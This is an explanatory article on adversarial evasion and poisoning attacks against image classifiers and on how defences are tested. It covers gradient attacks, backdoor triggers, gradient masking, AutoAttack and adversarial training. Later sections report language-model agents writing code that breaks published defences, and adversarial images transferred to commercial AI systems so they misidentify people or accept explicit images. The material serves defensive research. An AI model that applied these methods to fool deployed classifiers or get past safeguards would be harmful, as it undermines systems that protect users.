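# Defences against adversarial attacks on deep neural network classifiers, and the role of human supervision

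## What are evasion and poisoning attacks on a classifier?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many of the most accurate image classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting classifier misbehaves.

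Both kinds of attack were in use before deep learning became common. According to a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers fooled the simple classifiers inside spam filters in 2004, and in 2006 they poisoned a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two groups independently showed that gradients, the quantities engineers use to train a network, can also be used to find inputs that fool it.

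### How a classifier learns

CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. A deep neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, which a final formula can turn into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, cite a network that exceeds 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

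Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training program computes the gradient on a random batch of examples, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches until the average loss stops falling.

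The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the input adjustable. It then gives, for each of the 3,072 values in the photograph, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Most of the evasion attacks described below start from these directions.

### Threat models

Calling a classifier secure means little without a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

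NIST groups attacks by goal into those that make a system useless, those that make it give particular wrong answers, and those that extract private information. Only the first two concern the defences discussed here. Evasion attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. In an example from Li, Cheng and colleagues, an untargeted attack on a picture of a bagel succeeds if the classifier returns anything but "bagel", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the class the attacker chose, "piano".

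An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from complete to almost none. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the winning label. This limited access is often enough for an attack, and NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Intermediate cases are also common, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

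Most research on images limits the permitted change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest alteration that the threat model allows under a chosen norm, or measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so it allows a large alteration in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly the same. A limit on either norm is a stand-in for the requirement that a person would still give the picture its original label, which is harder to define precisely.

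Real attackers need not keep their changes small by either norm. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Other researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Resistance to changes within a small ε is therefore a narrow property, but researchers favour it because they can define it exactly and measure it.

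### Evasion as optimisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put evasion into the form that most later work uses. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is training turned around. The weights stay fixed, the input moves, and the loss goes up.

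Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. Every value in the image therefore changes by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The ℓ∞ norm limits only the largest change to any single value, so changing one value by the full ε does not reduce how much the others can change.

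A linear classifier shows why this is so effective. Suppose it separates cats from dogs by multiplying each of the 3,072 input values by a weight and adding up the products, with a positive total meaning "cat". Let the average magnitude of a weight be 0.01 and let ε be 8/255. No value may then move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness, about 3% of its range. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. A single change of this kind alters the total by about 0.0003. But all 3,072 of them push the same way, and the total moves by

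3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If a standard logistic formula converts the total into a probability, an image that scored +0.5 (a 62% chance of "cat") now scores −0.46 (39%), and the classifier's answer changes. Random noise of the same size would have little effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01, noise with randomly chosen signs typically shifts the total by only about 0.017. The attack therefore depends on choosing the direction of each change well, and in a linear model its effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

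A deep network is not linear, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which under the ℓ∞ norm moves any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. Attackers often run the procedure several times from random points within the budget and keep the best result.

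Repeating the gradient step makes the attack more effective. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One gradient-sign step fooled it on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. It is harder to tell whether a better search would find far worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues started the repeated-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their results are good evidence about the networks they examined but not a proof, and an attack's failure to find an adversarial example never shows that none exists.

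### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft adversarial examples, and submit them to the target model. Many of these examples will also fool the target, a property called transfer, so keeping a model's weights secret offers only partial protection.

How well an attack transfers depends on the method and on the pair of models. The ten-step attack that fooled ResNet-50 almost every time fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% of images, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. The cruder single-step attack did better on both, at 54.6% and 11.9%, presumably because the longer search had overfitted to ResNet-50. Attack designers have since found ways to reduce this overfitting. Wang and colleagues tested a variant that keeps some momentum from earlier steps and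 also uses gradients from neighbouring points, and it fooled the vision transformer on 31.9% of images.

These are averages over many images, but an attacker who gets one attempt cares about a single image. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites an analysis by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. The averages therefore overstate how useful transfer is when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

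### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers disagree about why such small changes are enough. Two explanations have shaped much of the debate: that the fault lies in the model, and that it lies in the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linear example generalises to deep networks. Designers build these networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train. A nearly linear function of thousands of inputs can add thousands of tiny changes into one large change. On this view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact end point. Their tests fitted this, as misclassified inputs formed long unbroken stretches along the gradient-sign direction. The account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task should arrive at similar weights and be vulnerable to perturbations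 in the same directions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified the same adversarial image of a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Later work supports this account's claim about the number of inputs better than its claim about linearity. The number of inputs does seem to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that, on one dataset, the perturbation needed for an untargeted attack shrank about fifteenfold, by mean squared size, as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. The study leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves. As for linearity, many networks are made up of exactly linear pieces, and if the account held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear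 Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they do not. The path in the gradient-sign direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than paths in random directions did. This rules out the literal claim, but not the looser claim that many small effects accumulate even as the function bends.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that they call non-robust features. They argue that these patterns predict the class well, but that people do not perceive or use them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Training for accuracy alone does not favour features that people recognise, such as ears and tails, over other patterns that predict equally well.

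In their central experiment, they took CIFAR-10 images and picked a random class for each one. They added a small perturbation until a standard network assigned the image to that class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled images, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they paired each class with one fixed wrong class, so that everything a person would recognise in the training images consistently indicated the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained separately on similar data will pick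 up the same fragile patterns.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how real these features are. They built image sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways, including methods that learn without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, ordinary training with labels on the non-robust set kept 64.5% of the accuracy achieved by training on natural images. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, kept 7.4%. On the robust set, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. That narrows the theory, but a classifier trained with labels is still vulnerable through the shortcuts it has learned.

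A newer proposal, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), is that vulnerability can arise from how networks store information. Networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the models had arranged their concepts differently and 98% of the time when the training data forced them into the same arrangement. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Image classifiers showed some of the same structure. The paper presents overlap as a sufficient but not necessary cause, and Ilyas and colleagues also allow that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with non-robust features, so the accounts are compatible.

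What a defence should try to do depends on which account is correct. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial example is a mistake only by human standards of similarity, and ordinary labels do not convey those standards. They infer that robust models will need human assumptions built into training. This inference is a large part of the case for training on people's judgements, although it does not show which judgements would help or how many a network would need.

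### Poisoning

Poisoning attacks take place at the training stage. The attacker may be an insider, a supplier, or anyone who can place material where a data collector will find it. NIST notes that even an adversary with little money could control a fraction of some public datasets. Attacks differ in their aim and in whether the attacker also controls the labels. Dirty-label poisoning attaches wrong labels to training examples. Clean-label poisoning alters the examples but leaves labels that look correct to a person, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

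Availability attacks lower a classifier's overall accuracy. In the simple dirty-label method, the attacker flips labels, which may require changing a large share of the training data. In a clean-label version, the attacker adds faint, carefully computed noise to training images and leaves the labels unchanged. In both cases the drop appears in routine accuracy checks, so defenders can usually tell that something has gone wrong.

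Targeted poisoning aims to make a classifier mislabel one input, or a handful, without changing the rest of its behaviour. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several examples that resemble the target under the wrong label. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels, is harder. In feature collision, a clean-label technique, the attacker takes an image from the class they want the target assigned to and alters it slightly until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. A labeller gives the altered image its proper label. During training, the network then learns to assign that region of the representation, including the target, to the labelled class.

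A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier err only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example, BadNets (2017), the attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The network learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it. The attacker must therefore alter both the training data and the input. Clean-label backdoors don't require relabelling but typically need more poisoned examples.

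Backdoors are hard to notice because they barely change performance on ordinary inputs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) quantifies this for a single artificial neuron, a model small enough to solve exactly. When the poisoned share π of the attacked class is small, accuracy on unaltered inputs changes only in proportion to π². In a purely linear model, the required trigger strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times stronger. If the neuron can adapt its internal feature to the data, the required strength scales only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction in poisoned examples requires a trigger about three times stronger. Real networks are far more complicated, but in experiments on three image collections, attackers also needed weaker triggers against networks that learned their own features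 than against networks whose features stayed frozen.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Evaluations of defences often use three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked or triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants.

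Attack success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an untargeted attack on all 1,000 leaves 300 correct. Robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 70% if every wrong answer counts, which is how Wang and colleagues define it, but 67% if only the 900 images the classifier originally got right are counted. For a backdoor, clean accuracy and attack success rate should be reported together, because the attacker wants both to be high.

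Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy against the attacks that testers tried, so testing with weak attacks overstates its robustness. Serious tests therefore use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

Defences work at different stages. Adversarial training trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, while other methods clean or screen inputs before classification. Certified defences have a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters a prediction. Against poisoning, defenders filter the data, change the training procedure or search the trained model for triggers. People can also help by deciding cases the classifier passes to them or by supplying judgements from which it learns.

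## How is a defence tested, and why have so many failed?

Testing a defence against every attack in a published toolkit may reveal little, even if most images are still classified correctly, because the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the defence. A real attacker may well have seen it, or can guess roughly how it works, and will adapt the attack to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, while its designers have to show that no attack works. No finite list of attacks can show that, and the best substitute is a determined adaptive attack.

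### What an adaptive attack changes

Attackers often have to change their loss function to suit the defence. Projected gradient descent increases whatever loss the attacker chooses, and for a plain classifier cross-entropy usually works. Suppose the defender adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on cross-entropy alone will then produce images that fool the classifier but set off the detector, so the defence will look strong. An adaptive attacker uses a loss that is high only when an image gets past both. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. It reports that many evaluations used inconsistent losses, so even a search that found the maximum loss could fail to produce an adversarial example.

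Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. For example, when a defence rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels, the output stays flat and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the image forwards through the real defence, but when they calculate the gradient they replace this step with a smooth function that resembles it. If the step returns something close to the original image, the replacement can simply leave the image unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong and the search takes more steps, but it usually still succeeds. Attackers can also search using the classifier's scores instead of gradients, which Tramèr and colleagues sometimes found more effective.

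Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence randomly resizes or shifts each image before classifying it, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and a perturbation that suits one random draw may fail on another. The attacker therefore works on the average over many draws. Write f_r(x) for the classifier's output on input x when the random draw is r. Then

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x),

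where E stands for the average over all possible draws, and r₁ to rₙ are n draws that the attacker makes independently. The attacker needs to know what kind of randomness the defence uses, but not which draw it will make next.

### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it hides or spoils them without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation is the classic case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*.

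Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. It relies on a temperature, T, in the formula that turns a network's scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Ordinary networks compute class probabilities at a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature makes those probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the defender first trains a network at a high temperature on the usual labels, then runs the training images through it and records the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". These probabilities become the labels for a second network, which has the same design and trains at the same temperature. The defender then sets the second network's temperature back to 1 before using it.

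With T = 100, the reported success rate of a targeted attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Reported clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

The reason is the change of temperature. Suppose a network with two classes, cat and dog, is trained at T = 100. To give "cat" a probability of 88%, it needs a cat score 200 points above the dog score, because the formula divides the gap by 100. In use, the gap is still 200 but T is 1, so the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic in these experiments stores as zero. A slight change to the image might reduce the gap to 195, but the stored probability and its gradient would still be zero. Papernot and colleagues measured the average gradient for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of them after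 distillation, and for 8 of them without it. They took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to small changes.

But dividing every score by the same number does not change which class scores highest, so lowering the temperature leaves every decision boundary in place. An image that was close to a boundary is still close to it, and an attacker can still use the gradients of the raw scores to find a way across. Papernot and colleagues noted that the temperature does not change the order of the classes, but they saw this as a reason to expect the protection to last. Their test attack used the gradients of the output probabilities, which distillation had flattened.

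Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that defensive distillation fails against optimisation-based attacks. Their preferred attack calculates its loss from the network's raw scores.

### Three re-evaluations

Distillation was not an isolated failure. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups of researchers took batches of published defences and attacked them again.

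*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers on the subject, against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed even against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who did not know there was a detector. Against a "perfect-knowledge" attacker, who had the detector's parameters, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One network with an extra output class for adversarial images caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored the extra class. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, with perturbations about 10% larger. A third kind of attacker, who knew the type of detector but not its parameters, trained a substitute and relied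 on attacks against it also working on the original.

Athalye and colleagues examined defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning venue. They included every accepted paper that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, nine in all, so they could not have picked only the weak ones. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Some included steps without usable gradients, and some used randomness. Others ran a long optimisation loop on each image before classifying it, which made the gradients vanish or explode. The researchers' attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models set by the original papers. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven dropped to 0%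 accuracy under attack, and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and broke all of them. Under attack, most were no more accurate than an undefended baseline. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

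By then, defenders had adequate tools for testing their defences. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Another was to combine a new idea with adversarial training and credit the new idea for the resulting robustness, even though many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

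Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they tested, which shows that peer review at the best conferences was poor evidence that a defence worked, even when the paper included an adaptive test. The result is not a failure rate for defences in general, because they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. They also do not call the underlying techniques worthless.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

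A careful adaptive attack takes skill and time, and two teams will rarely attack two defences equally hard. Researchers therefore also adopted a standard test, AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose, so poor tuning cannot make a defence look stronger than it is.

- **APGD-CE** is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts automatically when progress stalls.
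- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a loss made from a ratio of differences between scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated scores of the kind that distillation produces do not disrupt it.
- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, where the other gradient attacks search for the worst change within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

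An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models this way, robust accuracy was lower than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models using this fixed suite, so its scores can be compared directly, unlike figures from separate papers.

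A fixed suite of attacks can still miss weaknesses that other attacks find. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and others that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A leaderboard score also applies only to the kind of perturbation tested. When Dai and others tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models, accuracy under the worst of them was below random guessing.

### When the standard test has the wrong goal

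A recent family of defences shows that a strong standard test can fail even when the gradients are good. These defences give a classifier a second, "dummy" output for each class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". The defender trains the network to favour "cat" for ordinary cat pictures and "dummy cat" for adversarial ones. In use, the system treats either output as "cat".

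AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when any other output overtakes the true one. Suppose an attacked cat picture scores 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". By AutoAttack's criterion the attack has worked, but the system still answers "cat". The easiest way to lower the true class is to raise its dummy, so the search keeps heading for an outcome that does the defender no harm. To cause a real error, the attacker has to push some other class above both. With K real classes, the true class y and its dummy y + K, the condition is

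max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < max z_i over all i other than y and y + K.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack around that condition. It lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together, weighting each as needed. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it reduced the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence to 29.52%, from 58.61% under AutoAttack. About half of the apparent robustness therefore came from a mismatch between the defence and AutoAttack, the standard test. This mismatch is the inconsistent loss that Tramèr and colleagues had warned about six years earlier.

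### Can language models do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Large language models have since weakened that conclusion, because they can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) directed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an attack on AI-Guardian, a defence that had appeared at a top security conference that year. AI-Guardian overlays a secret pattern on each image before classifying it and scrambles the class labels in a secret order. Carlini supplied the ideas and GPT-4 wrote all the code. By comparing a model's responses to chosen inputs, the attack recovered the secrets perfectly on each of 100 test models. The designers had claimed 98% robustness, but targeted attacks on their own released models failed only 8% of the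 time. GPT-4 automated the programming more than the testing, because a person still had to work out why the defence was weak.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent built on a language model can break defences without a human attacker. It contains 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within a set limit on the changes. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original level. This is easier than breaking the defence completely, and success against one implementation does not prove that the underlying method fails.

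In the March 2025 version, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences (22%). Most of its failures were unrelated to the theory of robustness. It got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the form an attack needs, and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step then worked on 13, and the full iterative attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. The agent never found a way around obfuscated gradients. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

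The scores rose within months. In the conference version of the same paper, published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences on its own, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These results are for 2025 models, so current ones can do at least this well. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented state-of-the-art attack algorithms against language models, and proposes agent-driven attacks as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

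Another approach is to automate the checks that come before an attack. Talluri's AUTO-ART screens a model for masked gradients before running the tests that need more computation, and 92% of the configurations it flagged had them. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen misses, which matters more to anyone relying on a result that shows no masking.

A failed automated attack is weak evidence for a defence, since the agent may have been unable to run the code. But if the attack succeeds, it counts against the defence as much as a successful human attack would, because anyone can check the altered images.

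### Warning signs

Readers can spot some weak evaluations from the results alone. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest masked gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack should do better, as it did on the undefended ResNet-50.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means the gradients are misleading the search.
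- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.** With unlimited changes, an attacker could replace a cat with a real photograph of a dog.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.**
- **A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.**

AI-Guardian's evaluation showed one of these signs. Its designers claimed that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini observes that this could be true only if the network classified images while ignoring almost everything in them.

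Masking can also be accidental. Talluri cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings, so designers who never meant to mask gradients should run these checks too. Passing them is not enough, because they test for bad gradients and may not reveal a badly chosen goal. It also helps to ask whether the designers attacked the whole system, including any detector or cleaning step, and whether they averaged over enough random draws. Results on MNIST alone deserve suspicion, because Carlini and Wagner found that some defences made attacks on its digits slightly harder but made no visible difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

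### Is the white-box attacker realistic?

Defenders often reply that these re-evaluations assume too much, because attackers rarely have white-box access, and a defence that fails against someone who knows everything about it might still stop someone who doesn't. AI-Guardian's designers, for example, argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the secret pattern stored there.

The reply is partly right, since a company that keeps its model private and limits queries does face weaker attackers, and a defence that makes them work harder has some value. But the claim that a defence works against weaker attackers needs its own test. Attackers with limited knowledge can still adapt to a defence, so running old attacks against a secret model doesn't show that the defence works. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength.

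Attackers can also learn a defence's secrets from the model's answers. On 28-by-28-pixel digits, Carlini needed only 785 queries, and no access to the server, to find which pixels AI-Guardian's hidden pattern covered. Often attackers don't need access to the target model at all. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using a method about a decade old and only publicly available image models. They then showed the images to commercial systems whose designs and weights they did not know, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make such systems misidentify people or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The experiment shows that attacks built on public models can transfer to closed commercial systems. However, these systems answer questions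 about images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and the experiment tested none of the defences described above, so it is not evidence that those defences fail in black-box use.

White-box tests also have a practical advantage. A classifier that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, and will remain robust if its weights leak. A defence that depends on secrecy stops working once the secret is known, and replacing a leaked model may mean training a new one. The exception is randomness that the system generates afresh for each input. However, the randomised defences tested by Athalye and colleagues failed even though the attacker did not know the random values in advance.

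## How far does training on adversarial examples protect a classifier?

Adversarial training trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. It held up better than most defences in the 2018 re-evaluation by Athalye and colleagues. Huang, Chen and Lin note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that every competitive model on RobustBench relies on it. However, it gives only partial protection. The best models label about three quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8/255, and they often do much worse against kinds of changes they were not trained on.

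### One training step

Where ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are, adversarial training lowers it on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section. The defender tries to choose weights that keep this maximum low.

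Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program alternates between them. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of, say, 1,024 images with their labels.
2. Attack each image using the network's current weights. Start from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and take ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original, correct labels.
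4. Update the weights to lower that loss, as in ordinary training.

The next batch faces a new attack on the updated weights, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a fixed set of altered images.

Suppose the network gives a cat photograph a 90% chance of being a cat, but gives the attacked copy only 2%. In ordinary training, the photograph contributes a loss of 0.1 and hardly changes the weights. Adversarial training uses the attacked copy instead, which contributes a loss of 3.9, so the update goes largely towards correcting that error.

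Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although the best attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the attack has found the true maximum of the loss. Ten attack steps only approximate that maximum, so the network learns to resist a strong attack but isn't guaranteed to resist the strongest one.

### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and others proposed a widely used variant, TRADES, in 2019. It splits the loss into two parts:

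loss = L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ), with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. The first part is low when the network labels unaltered images correctly. The second is low when an attack cannot change the network's answer much, whether or not that answer is right. The number β sets how much weight the second part gets.

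If an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 90% to 60% in a two-class network, the first part of the loss is about 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 5, the total is 1.24, and the stability term makes up more than nine tenths of it.

Raising β improves robustness at the expense of clean accuracy only up to a point. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% when β was 3 and then fell to 70.69%, so giving stability more weight beyond that point made both measures worse. Earlier work had found that a β of 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that long held the CIFAR-10 records.

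### The cost of the inner attack

Each of the ten attack steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with this attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Attacking with a single gradient-sign step takes less computation but can fail badly.

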